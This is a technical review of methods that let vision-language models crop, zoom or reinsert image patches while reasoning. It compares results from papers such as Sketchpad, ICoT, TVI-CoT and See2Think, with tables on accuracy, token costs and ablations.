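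Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 VisProg results per task to find its mistakes. On GQA, a test of multi-step questions about photographs, wrong programs were the largest source of error and affected 16% of the samples. For two other tasks, they used the illustrated summary of each step to see where a program had failed, then reworded the instruction, for example by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". This raised the score for labelling objects from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100 and accuracy on image editing from 59.8% to 66.4%. In Sketchpad, the model does this inspection itself.

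### When the model is too weak to run the loop

*Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Sketchpad with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The model scored 49.1% on V\*Bench with Sketchpad and 51.7% when it answered directly. On the perception test BLINK, it scored 58.2% with Sketchpad and 60.7% when it answered directly.

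The researchers then classified 100 wrong answers from each of several methods that build on Sketchpad. When the model wrote several complete attempts and picked one, the most common problem was code that failed to run properly, mostly on questions about photographs. The researchers suggest that the tools worked poorly on these images and that the model's code did not handle the tools' errors.

A separate check after each step helped much more. In beam search, GPT-4o-mini proposed several next steps, judged each partial attempt five times, and continued only with the four it most often judged correct. This raised its V\*Bench score with Sketchpad to 64.3%. The same procedure with purely written steps scored 37.8%, worse than answering directly, so on this test the checks helped only when the steps included pictures. The checks also multiplied the number of model calls.

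### What the loop costs

Image-of-Thought always needs two model calls. A closed loop needs one call per operation and one more for the answer, although a single call is enough if the model answers at once. Every call resends the long prompt as well as the images. Let P be the number of tokens in the opening prompt, including the image, and d the number that each turn adds. For n operations, the total input is

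closed loop: (n + 1)·P + d·n(n + 1)/2

open loop: 2P + n·d

The table uses invented but plausible values, with P = 4,000 and d = 1,500.

| Operations | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 46,500 | 15,500 |

Compared with planning every operation in advance, a closed loop uses less compute when the model can answer immediately, the same amount for one operation, and about three times as much for five. It is also slower, because the model has to read each result before the next operation can start.

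Hu and colleagues report how many tokens GPT-4o used per question. Dividing the extra tokens by the gain in accuracy gives the approximate number of extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer.

| Test | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Gain in points | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 26,647 | $0.133 | 14.3 | $0.93 |
| Matching points between images | 16,988 | $0.085 | 7.5 | $1.13 |
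| Relative depth | 14,078 | $0.070 | 12.1 | $0.58 |
| MMVP | 11,870 | $0.059 | 1.0 | $5.90 |
| Whether two points connect | 2,819 | $0.014 | 2.3 | $0.61 |

V\*Bench uses the most tokens, probably because one window search can return several pictures at once. The network task uses far fewer because it starts from text and its prompt omits the descriptions of the vision functions. MMVP questions don't need the loop, and each additional correct answer there took about six times as many tokens as on V\*Bench.

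The dollar figures all work out to $5 per million tokens, so Hu and colleagues seem to have applied one price to all tokens. Providers usually charge more for text the model writes, so the real cost was probably a little higher. The last column also leaves out the small cost of the plain answer that the loop replaces.

The token limit can change which method does better. On maximum flow problems, Lin and colleagues found that Sketchpad did worse than written reasoning alone when the limit per attempt was low, and much better when it was high. They suggest that under the low limit, the pictures used tokens the model needed for more steps.

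### From the prompt into the model

Sketchpad's loop depends on a long prompt and several outside models. Newer models learn in training to run a similar loop. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, as cropping, zooming and rotating images as part of their chain of thought, without separate specialised models. With Sketchpad, GPT-4o had to name an object and rely on a detector to find it, while o3 chooses the region itself.

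OpenAI reports that o3 scores 95.7% on V\*Bench and says this largely solves the test. If the 191 original questions were used, o3 got about eight wrong. OpenAI compared o3 with its earlier models, which differ from it in much more than image operations, so the score does not show how much the crops contributed. OpenAI also says the models sometimes perform unnecessary image operations, can misread a picture even after a correct crop, and can reach different answers by different routes when they repeat a problem. It has since removed o3 from ChatGPT and deprecated it for developers.

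Google added a similar loop, called Agentic Vision, to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes three stages, Think, Act and Observe, which closely match Sketchpad's thought, action and observation. The model writes Python code that crops, rotates or draws on the image, and the result is added to its context. In one example, it counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box on each. Doshi reports that code execution improves quality by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks, but does not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

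The tool used with the open model Qwen3-VL shows what such a loop looks like from the inside. In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba print its full definition. The model calls one function, which takes three inputs:

- the corners of a box, as numbers from 0 to 1,000 in each direction
- a label for the object in the box
- the index of the picture to crop, where 0 is the original and higher numbers are earlier crops.

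The software around the model can be short:

```
pictures = [photo]
for turn in range(10):
    reply = model(question, pictures, earlier_replies)
    if reply contains an answer: stop
    box, i = read_request(reply)
    pictures.append(crop(pictures[i], box))
```

The index lets the model crop an earlier crop, which also makes the box more precise. On a photograph 8,000 pixels wide, one unit of the scale equals 8 pixels. If the first crop covers a quarter of that width, one unit equals 2 pixels when the model crops again.

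### Where these models still go wrong

Without a separate detector, models still had difficulty finding the right place in the image. The same researchers tested three models with this crop tool on V\*Bench in 2026 and inspected every failed attempt.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsuccessful attempts | Attempts that failed to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.5% | 22 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.1% | 19 | 15 |
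| Qwen3.7-Max | 95.3% | 9 | 9 |

In 41 of the 50 failures, the model failed mainly because it never obtained a view containing the evidence it needed. A better model made fewer such mistakes, but they remained the most common kind. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B was also much less certain about box coordinates than about its ordinary reasoning, with an average token entropy of 0.522 for coordinates, 0.229 for reasoning and 0.006 for the final answer.

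Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't target this weakness well, because it usually rewards a whole attempt for a correct final answer. A good crop earns nothing if the model then misreads it, and a useless crop earns a reward if the model guesses correctly. The researchers' training method instead stops at an uncertain crop and samples several alternatives from the same starting text. Another model grades each crop −1, 0 or 1 for whether it contains enough evidence to support the known answer. The training signal for a crop with grade r is

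(r − mean of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where the group consists of the alternative crops and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This signal applies only to the tokens that chose the region. The rest of the attempt is still trained on the final answer. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 88.0% to 92.7% on V\*Bench, compared with 90.1% when the researchers rewarded only whole attempts. The difference between the two training methods is about five questions out of 191, so it could be chance, but the new method also led by about three points on two tests with larger images.

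The best scores on V\*Bench are now close to the maximum. The scores below come from different test settings, and the two for GPT-4o probably include additional questions.

| Model | Year | Image operations | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | None | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | None | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Sketchpad | 80.3 |
| o3 | 2025 | Built in | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | None listed | 91.1 |
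| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Code execution | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Crop tool | 95.3 |

The two Qwen3.5 rows are the most informative because they use the same model. Code execution added 4.7 points, or nine questions, about a third of the 14.3 points that Sketchpad added to GPT-4o. As models get better at reading fine detail on their own, the loop has less to add on V\*Bench. HR-Bench 8K, which uses much larger images, leaves more room for improvement. With the zoom tool, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 93.7% on V\*Bench and 82.4% on HR-Bench 8K.

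### What a developer still has to ask for

Developers no longer need a long prompt to teach a model like Gemini 3 Flash when to zoom. According to Google's documentation, the model detects when details are too small and writes code to crop the image around them. Developers still have to turn on code execution when calling the model. At launch, according to Doshi, they also had to ask explicitly for the model to rotate an image or do calculations from one.

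It is often worth asking the model to zoom as well. Vohra and Xu found that Gemini often answers confidently and wrongly when a detail has disappeared from the shrunken image, and a model that doesn't detect the loss may not zoom unless asked. Google's *Agentic vision* guide, written for its Gemini Robotics models, switches code execution on and still asks the model to zoom and crop for a clearer view. It also recommends a low thinking level for finding objects and a higher one for counting, and specifies the format of the answer. Developers who want to see the annotated image have to ask for it in the prompt.

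With an open model, the developer also has to write the code for the loop, which defines the crop tool in the prompt, reads the model's requests, converts its coordinates to pixels and returns each crop. The code should cut crops from the full-size photograph, and it needs a limit on the number of turns. The Qwen3-VL experiments allowed ten turns and ended an attempt at the first invalid request. A developer could instead return the error message and let the model try again.

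## Inserting patches of the image into the model's own text

With an open model, a developer's software can add to the model's input while the model is still writing. Gao and colleagues' method, Interleaved-modal Chain-of-Thought (ICoT), uses this to insert pieces of the image between the model's sentences. ICoT needs no training or outside tools, whereas Image-of-Thought calls a separate program for every picture.

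### How the method picks patches

The prompt can be as simple as "Let's think step by step." The model reasons in ordinary sentences, and the software keeps the visual tokens that the encoder computed from the image at the start. A line break usually marks the end of one step, so each time the model writes one, the software does the following:

1. It reads how much attention the line break gives to each visual token, averaged over all the model's layers.
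2. It selects the n tokens with the highest averages.
3. It puts them back in their original order in the image, row by row.
4. It adds copies of them to the sequence, and the model writes its next sentence.

Gao and colleagues call this attention-driven selection. In symbols,

A[i] = (1/L) · Σₗ aₗ[i]

V = { f[i] : i is among the n largest entries of A }

where aₗ[i] is the attention from the line break to visual token i in layer l, L is the number of layers, and f[i] is the vector for that token.

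Suppose the photograph of the kitchen shelf has only six patches, the model has two layers, and n is 2. The model has just written "I need to find the jar to the left of the blue mug", followed by a line break. These attention scores are invented:

| Patch | Content | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wall | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Wall | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | Lamp | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
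| 4 | Left jar | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Blue mug | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 6 | Right jar | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The scores in each layer add up to less than one because the line break also attends to text. Patch 5 has the highest average, followed by patch 4. The software restores their order and inserts patch 4, then patch 5. If the lamp had averaged 0.14, it would have replaced the left jar.

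The researchers tried n = 32, 64, 128 and 256 and settled on 64. Chameleon-7B, an open model from 2024, cuts an image into 1,024 patches, so 64 patches cover a sixteenth of the image. Qwen2-VL-7B, the other model they tested, has larger patches, so they used about 16 there.

### What a copied patch can add

ICoT works only if the developer can read the model's attention weights and insert vectors partway through a reply. Commercial services generally allow neither, so the method is limited to models the developer can run directly. Even then, the developer has to use attention code that returns the weights, and storing them takes extra memory.

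The inserted patches add no new detail because they are copies of vectors the model already has. ICoT also doesn't run the encoder again, so it doesn't get the benefit Ge and colleagues found from enlarging pixels the model had already received.

The copies can put part of the image next to the sentence that needs it. Gao and colleagues tested a way to do this with less computation. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, and they copied those for the selected patches instead of inserting the vectors as new input. Scores fell by 0.5 to 1.3 points. They attribute the drop to the stored results being tied to the patch's original position in the sequence. Inserted vectors also pass through the model's layers again, so the model can process them using its reasoning so far.

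### Three tests and a text-overlap score

M3CoT contains 11,459 multi-step reasoning questions in science, mathematics and common sense. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) notes that M3CoT's makers removed questions that could be solved without the image. ScienceQA, the science question set Zhang and colleagues used for Multimodal-CoT, is more uniform. LLaVA-W requires long free-form answers, which the researchers compared with reference answers written by GPT-4V.

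The score for LLaVA-W is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has m words, the answer has a words and the reference has r words, then

P = m/a, R = m/r, ROUGE-L = 2PR/(P + R)

If the reference is "a man flies a kite in a field" and the answer is "a man is flying a kite", the shared sequence is "a man a kite". Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/8, and the ROUGE-L score is 57 out of 100. The wrong answer "a man is flying a flag" still scores 43. ROUGE-L therefore depends as much on wording as on whether the model read the image correctly.

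Without any worked examples in the prompt, the scores were as follows:

| Model and test | Direct answer | Text-only reasoning | ICoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, M3CoT | 43.6 | 40.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ScienceQA | 56.3 | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-W | 32.7 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Chameleon-7B, M3CoT | 29.1 | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| Chameleon-7B, ScienceQA | 47.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Chameleon-7B, LLaVA-W | 13.1 | 20.4 | 25.2 |

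Text-only reasoning lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 3.5 points on M3CoT and 5.0 on ScienceQA compared with answering directly, while ICoT scored half a point higher than direct answering. That gain could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference between two independent scores would be about 0.7 points even on all 11,459 M3CoT questions, and the test set contains only some of them.

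The headline 14% relative gain comes from Chameleon's score on LLaVA-W. Scores on this test depend partly on style. Adding one worked example raised Chameleon's direct-answer score from 13.1 to 23.9, a much larger change than ICoT's 3.1-point lead over its closest competitor.

### Why written reasoning can lower accuracy

Other researchers have found the same harm from text-only reasoning. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers scored below direct ones for both of its models on all three tests. The losses were about four points on reading charts and less than one on counting and comparing simple shapes.

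In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) looked for the cause using two-choice questions about depth and position. Written reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six out of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Much of the loss came from one set of drawn, overlapping shapes. Without that set, only three models lost accuracy and one gained. Meaningless filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn, left accuracy within 2.3 points of direct answering, so the loss came from the content of the reasoning.

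The models tended to write a false statement about the picture and then give an answer that matched it. Of 3,014 questions about overlapping shapes that a model answered correctly without written reasoning but incorrectly with it, 57% had reasoning that ended in a false statement about which shape was in front. In another 24%, the reasoning ended in a true statement, but the model then chose the wrong option.

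This is a problem for any method that relies on showing the image again. When Zhang did so after the reasoning, the models recovered at most 0.8 points. ICoT inserts patches before each new sentence, so it could in principle prevent a false statement, but it has less chance of correcting one the model has already written.

The harm also depends on the model. None of the six recent closed models that Zhang tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, lost accuracy by writing first. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* reports that on the social questions in M3CoT, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 2.3 and that of OpenAI's o1, which already reasons before it replies, by 15.2. A method that mainly undoes this harm is less useful for models that don't show it.

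### What the ablations tested

An ablation removes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes. Gao and colleagues ran their ablation on Chameleon-7B, with one worked example in the prompt. In the full method, a person chooses the patches shown in that example.

| Version | M3CoT | ScienceQA | LLaVA-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32.3 | 53.4 | 27.6 |
| No patches inserted during reasoning | 29.2 | 52.4 | 24.5 |
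| Random patches in the worked example | 30.6 | 52.8 | 25.9 |
| Both changes | 29.1 | 51.0 | 23.0 |

Inserting patches during reasoning raised scores by about three points on M3CoT and LLaVA-W and one point on ScienceQA. Well-chosen patches in the example added less. Scores fell by about one point on average when the model produced the example itself using ICoT. The researchers attribute this drop to stray patches that don't form a continuous piece of the image.

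The random patches appeared only in the worked example. During the model's own reasoning, the software always inserted the patches with the most attention. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the right patches from the benefit of any extra visual tokens at that point. Inserting random patches after each line break would have separated the two.

Gao and colleagues also describe how answers get worse if the model writes the trigger token too often. A reply that lists ten items on separate lines would trigger ten insertions, or 640 extra vectors on Chameleon, even if the items have nothing to do with the picture. They also consider inserting a fixed number of patches a weakness, since objects differ in size.

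### How the method did in other hands

*Let's Think with Images Efficiently!* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Low-Quality Reasoning in MLLMs* (Tu, Ye and colleagues) later ran ICoT on Qwen2-VL-7B as a baseline for their own methods. Their ICoT results, again without worked examples, differ widely from the original ones.

| Test | Tested by | Direct answer | ICoT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
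| M3CoT | Gao and colleagues | 43.6 | 44.1 | +0.5 |
| M3CoT | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 33.0 | 38.0 | +5.0 |
| M3CoT | Tu and colleagues | 46.8 | 46.5 | −0.3 |
| ScienceQA | Gao and colleagues | 56.3 | 56.8 | +0.5 |
| ScienceQA | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 70.9 | 54.2 | −16.7 |
| ScienceQA | Tu and colleagues | 76.2 | 72.5 | −3.7 |

The score for a direct answer varies by 14 points on M3CoT and 20 on ScienceQA, though the model and the tests have the same names. Differences in prompts, answer matching or sampling must cause this variation, which is far larger than the half-point gain in the original paper. Researchers also have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, so the two later results may understate what ICoT can do.

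Tu and colleagues tested ICoT most broadly, on four models and eight tests. On three of the four models, its average was below that of direct answers. Qwen2-VL averaged 59.0 with direct answers, 57.3 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 58.1 with ICoT. ICoT used about 238 tokens per question on that model, compared with 36 for a direct answer. InternVL3-8B's average dropped much more, from 70.3 with direct answers to 58.9 with ICoT, and its score on the mathematics test MathVista fell from 57.8 to 32.2. Text-only reasoning lowered that model's scores much less, so the inserted patches themselves probably disrupted its replies.

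On V\*Bench, which asks about small objects, ICoT changed the four models' scores by between −2.2 and +0.5 points compared with direct answers. This is what one would expect from patches that add no new detail.

### Whether attention finds the right patches

Li and Ma (2025), in *AIM-CoT*, tested whether the patches with the most attention cover the relevant objects. They used segmentation software to outline the key objects named in each question and its correct answer, and counted a hit when the selected area and the outlined area overlapped by more than half of their combined area. ICoT's selection was a hit for 18.7% of sampled M3CoT questions and 24.3% of sampled ScienceQA questions.

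This measure is strict for a method that selects a fixed number of patches. If an object covers 20 patches and all of them are among the 64 selected, the overlap is 20/64, or 31%, which counts as a miss. But Li and Ma also hid the 50 regions with the most attention, and ICoT's scores fell by less than 1%. Either those regions held little that the model needed, or the rest of the image supplied the same information.

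Their own method, which also requires no training, replaces the attention ranking with a measure of uncertainty. It estimates how much inserting each candidate region would reduce the entropy of the model's next token, and picks the region with the largest reduction. It inserts a region when attention shifts sharply from the text towards the image, instead of at every line break. On M3CoT, Qwen2-VL scored 44.7 with this method, 44.1 with ICoT and 43.6 when answering directly. The gains were larger for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on ScienceQA, where accuracy was 76.8 with the new method, 75.1 with ICoT and 73.5 for direct answers. Better selection therefore improved accuracy over ICoT by less than two points on these tests.

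### Inserting whole objects, and only when unsure

DaP-ICoT, the method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, inserts a picture only when the model seems unsure. After each written step, it computes

C = (1/T) · Σᵢ (score of the first choice − score of the second choice)

over the T tokens of the step. A small C means that the model often had two nearly equal candidates for the next token. If C is below a threshold, the method inserts one picture, and otherwise the model continues in text. The researchers set the threshold on M3CoT's validation questions, and accuracy was highest at 0.2.

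Each inserted picture shows a complete object. SAM2, a successor of the Segment Anything Model, divides the image into objects beforehand, and the method picks the one that best matches the step just written. This avoids scattered patches, but it again requires an outside tool, which ICoT did not need.

| Qwen2-VL-7B, no worked examples | M3CoT | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33.0 | 70.9 |
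| ICoT | 38.0 | 54.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 49.9 | 74.4 |
| DaP-ICoT | 57.2 | 75.9 |
| DaP-ICoT, without the confidence check | 42.8 | 55.1 |
| DaP-ICoT, without whole objects | 43.4 | 55.5 |

On ScienceQA, the full method scored 5.0 points higher than answering directly, but with either of its parts removed it scored more than 15 points lower than answering directly. Inserting pictures badly was thus much worse than inserting none. The gain on M3CoT is harder to interpret because the direct-answer score of 33.0 is well below what the other two groups measured for the same model.

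DaP-ICoT also used an average of 314 tokens per M3CoT question, 72.6% fewer than ICoT's 1,146. Most of the saving presumably came from shorter text, since the drop in inserted visual tokens from 240 to 16 accounts for only 224 of the 832 tokens saved.

Skipping the reasoning on easy questions also saves tokens. Tu and colleagues first ask for a direct answer and measure the entropy of its first token. On M3CoT, Qwen2-VL got 97% of the questions right in the most confident tenth and 24% in the least confident tenth. Their method keeps the direct answer when entropy is low and otherwise reasons step by step. During that reasoning, it multiplies the attention to relevant patches by a constant, rather than inserting patches into the text, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Qwen2-VL averaged 63.7 with this method, at 68 tokens per question, compared with 59.0 for direct answers.

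### Training a model to look again

The largest controlled gain comes from *TVI-CoT* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trains the model. It adds three special tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL-8B, for thinking, looking and answering. When the model writes the looking token, a small trained module compares the model's current state with every visual token and selects 32 of them by default. The result goes into the sequence before the next written step. Like ICoT, TVI-CoT reuses vectors that the encoder has already computed, so it adds no new detail.

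The researchers trained the model on about 150,000 examples of reasoning with marked image regions, most of them written or checked by other models. The training loss has two parts:

loss = (error in predicting the text) + 0.1 × (error in choosing the regions)

Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 64.3% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and from 56.4% to 60.2% on MathVerse, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams. MathVerse has versions of its problems that put more or less of the information in the picture. The gain was 6.2 points when all the information was in the picture and 2.2 points when most of it was in the text. For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the gains on five tests averaged under two points.

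These experiments include the control that ICoT lacked, which replaces the module's chosen regions with random ones during reasoning. Accuracy fell to 51.2% on MMMU and 52.3% on MathVerse, below the original model's scores on both, so the content of the inserted patches matters, at least for this model. Training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain either, because with no visual tokens retrieved the scores were 58.9% and 55.2%, close to the original model's.

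The number of looks matters as well:

| Looks per question | MMMU | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 58.2 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| Model decides | 64.3 | 60.2 |

Inserting image patches four times on every question gave worse results than never inserting them, which fits Gao and colleagues' observation about a trigger that fires too often. Letting the model decide when to insert patches gave the best results on both tests and took only 12% longer than the original model.

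Selecting patches has limits even when they are inserted at the right time. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, point out that a patch includes everything inside it, relevant or not, and that some evidence isn't in any one place. For example, finding the dominant colour of a picture requires looking at all of it. They instead train a module to compute new vectors from the whole image for each sub-question, so that a step can use the overall layout or a relation between distant objects. However, a person can no longer check such a step by looking at a cut-out, because the vectors don't correspond to any particular piece of the image.

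## Do models use the pictures they get back?

A model can score higher when it gets images back even if it ignores what they show, because an extra turn, a written plan or a stricter answer format could each raise the score. Zhou and colleagues' tests could not rule this out because none used irrelevant pictures. In 2025 and 2026, several groups withheld, corrupted or replaced the returned images to find out what they contribute.

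### Usefulness and dependence

These experiments address two easily confused questions, whether a returned image raises accuracy and whether the model's answer depends on the image. A test can answer the first by comparing scores with and without the image, and the second by changing only the image.

A model's answers can depend on crops that don't improve its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both with and without crops, but only 45 when the crops show the wrong objects. The original crops are not useful, but its answers still depend on the crops it receives. Now suppose another model's score rises by ten points when it gets a crop tool and stays there when every crop contains random noise. In that case, something other than the content of the crops raised the score.

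### Four ways to answer the same questions

Yan and colleagues designed See2Think to test both usefulness and dependence. It has 1,200 questions, 100 in each of 12 categories. Of these, 600 are about flat, structured images, such as geometry problems and circuit diagrams, 200 are about the attributes, number and relative positions of objects in computer-generated 3D scenes, and 400 are about real-world situations, such as which move a robot arm should make next.

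To remove questions that don't require the image, the researchers had a VLM write a detailed caption of each image. The VLM received the question along with instructions not to answer it. Another model then tried to answer five times from the caption alone, and the researchers dropped the question if it was right three or more times. The filter is not strict, since a question that the second model answers correctly 40% of the time still has a 68% chance of staying in. But it removes the questions that are easiest to answer from a caption. The researchers also deleted the answer options from all but 127 questions to make guessing harder.

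Each model answered every question in four settings:

- **Text reasoning:** the model writes a full solution from the original image.
- **Planned actions:** the model can propose operations, such as highlighting an object, but no software carries them out. The prompt tells it not to treat a proposal as evidence.
- **Executed actions:** software carries out each request and returns the picture before the model writes its next step.
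- **Corrupted pictures:** the procedure is the same, but the returned picture looks natural and contains false information relevant to the question. The model receives no warning.

| Model | Text reasoning | Planned actions | Executed actions | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
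| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Executing the actions did not clearly help any model. The difference between two independent scores on 1,200 questions has a standard error of about two points, so GPT-5.5's 5.6-point loss is probably real. The other three models' differences between text reasoning and executed actions could be due to chance.

The pictures did not cause all of GPT-5.5's loss. In the text setting, a model writes its whole solution in one reply. With executed actions, it writes one step per reply and has to request an operation in the first. On geometry, GPT-5.5 scored 81% with text reasoning, 60% with planned actions and 46% with executed ones. More than half of that drop was already present with planned actions, where the model receives no new pictures, so the change of format probably caused that part. GPT-5.5 also scored higher on geometry with corrupted pictures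 (55%) than with the ones it requested.

### Accurate pictures broke as many answers as they fixed

Poor drawing could explain the missing gain, since the returned pictures scored only about 0.61 out of 1 on average for matching the models' requests. If it were the only cause, the pictures that did match should have raised accuracy.

The models did not use the pictures they got back. Yan and colleagues report how often answers changed between the planned and executed settings, by question type and picture grade, and I calculated these totals from their rates.

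| Grade for the returned picture | Attempts | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (did not follow the request) | 285 | 23 | 41 |
| 1 (followed it fully) | 1,375 | 121 | 121 |

Pictures that did not match the request made answers worse overall, while pictures that matched it had no net effect. Some answers would have changed between two identical runs, so many of the 242 changes in the bottom row may have nothing to do with the pictures. Better drawing seems to remove a source of error without adding information, which fits with the models already having the original image in every setting.

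### What software drew the pictures

Whether these results apply to ordinary crops depends on how the software made the pictures. The software, which Yan and colleagues call a renderer, receives the current image and a structured request that gives the operation, the coordinates and sometimes a label, but not the question. It is supposed to make only that edit. Yan and colleagues do not name the program or say whether it draws with fixed code or a generative image model. An image editor made the corrupted pictures by following a written prompt that included the question and told it to alter the key areas.

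A crop function returns exactly the pixels inside the four coordinates it is given, so the only possible mistake is to choose the wrong region. A highlight, a traced path or a label can be misplaced or unclear, and a generative editor may also redraw parts of the scene. Crops and zooms are two of See2Think's nine kinds of action and have no separate scores, so the figure of 0.61 is weak evidence about exact crops. Whether See2Think's other results apply to exact crops is untested.

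### Where corrupted pictures changed the answers

The four models' overall scores fell by 0.9 to 4.4 points when they received corrupted pictures instead of the ones they had asked for. Averaged across the models, nearly all of the loss was on questions about 3D scenes.

| Type of question | Text reasoning | Planned actions | Executed actions | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and structured | 47.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
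| 3D scenes | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Real-world | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.4 |

In the 3D row, the models relied on the pictures they got back but didn't benefit from them. Accuracy with correctly requested pictures was about the same as with text reasoning, and corrupted pictures lowered it by almost 14 points. o3 fell the most, from 67.5% to 48.0%, and GPT-5.5 fell the least, from 52.5% to 47.5%. The models followed the false pictures even though the original image was still in their input.

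A plausible reason is that the 3D questions concern details an edit can easily falsify, such as how many objects stand to the left of a bus. In one case, altered markers changed o3's count from two to five. A circuit diagram or a graph already contains most of the information needed to answer the question, and a model may rely on its first reading.

The corruption test can both overstate and understate how much models use the pictures. Answers changed on between 33% and 54% of all questions, depending on the model, but these shares overstate the effect because two identical runs would also give some different answers. The image editor also often failed to corrupt the picture properly, which could hide some of the effect. People checked 120 cases against five criteria, and only 68 passed all five. In those 68, the models answered 29 questions correctly with the proper picture and 23 with the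 corrupted one. This drop of 8.8 points is larger than the overall drop, but it rests on a net change of six answers.

### Replacing crops with noise

Liu and colleagues ran the best-known test for exact crops on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that learned to crop through reinforcement learning. They let each model reason and crop as usual, then changed one part of the record and had the model produce its final answer again. They either had GPT-4o introduce mistakes into the written steps through small edits or replaced every crop with random noise.

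| Model and test | Unchanged | Mistakes in the text | Noise instead of crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V\*Bench | 89.0 | 75.9 | 88.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V\*Bench | 87.4 | 79.2 | 88.0 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.8 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.7 | 70.6 | 73.0 |

With noise, DeepEyes answered one fewer of the 191 V\*Bench questions correctly, and Pixel-Reasoner answered one more. With mistakes in the text, DeepEyes answered 25 fewer correctly. Covering only the evidence inside the crop had an effect similar to noise, lowering the two models' scores by 0.5 and 1.1 points.

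The models may still have used their crops. The test keeps the written steps, and when a model crops more than once, it writes the later steps after seeing the earlier crops. If the model has already written that the helmet is white, that finding stays in the text when the crop is replaced with noise. See2Think instead corrupts each picture before the model writes its next step, so the false information can also enter the text.

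The two changes also differ in strength, because the mistaken text contains false information while the noise contains none. A model that receives a useless crop can go back to the original image, which is still in its input. A crop that shows something false, such as a helmet of another colour, would be a closer match for a false sentence. The results do show that these models rarely needed the crop when they gave their final answer.

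### Training a model without the pictures

A model trained to expect pictures may also fail a test without them simply because the input is unfamiliar. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* by removing the pictures during training as well. Their method, TextCall, keeps the model's written plan and the code for each crop, but replaces every returned image with a short note that the image output was skipped.

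They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 65,000 records of tool use. One copy received the pictures and the other received the notes, and each was tested under the same conditions it was trained in. The comparison also includes the model without this training, both when it answers directly and when it works in tool mode, where it can write code to crop the image over several turns.

| Test | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, tool mode | Trained with pictures | Trained with notes |
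|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 80.6 | 62.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.3 | 54.8 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 68.6 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 67.5 |
| MMStar | 62.8 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 75.5 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| CV-Bench 3D | 84.8 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| Average | 73.9 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 71.2 |

The copy that never received a returned picture did slightly better on four of the six tests and worse by about one point or less on the other two. It also took 2.9 seconds per V\*Bench question instead of 4.1, because it had no extra images to process.

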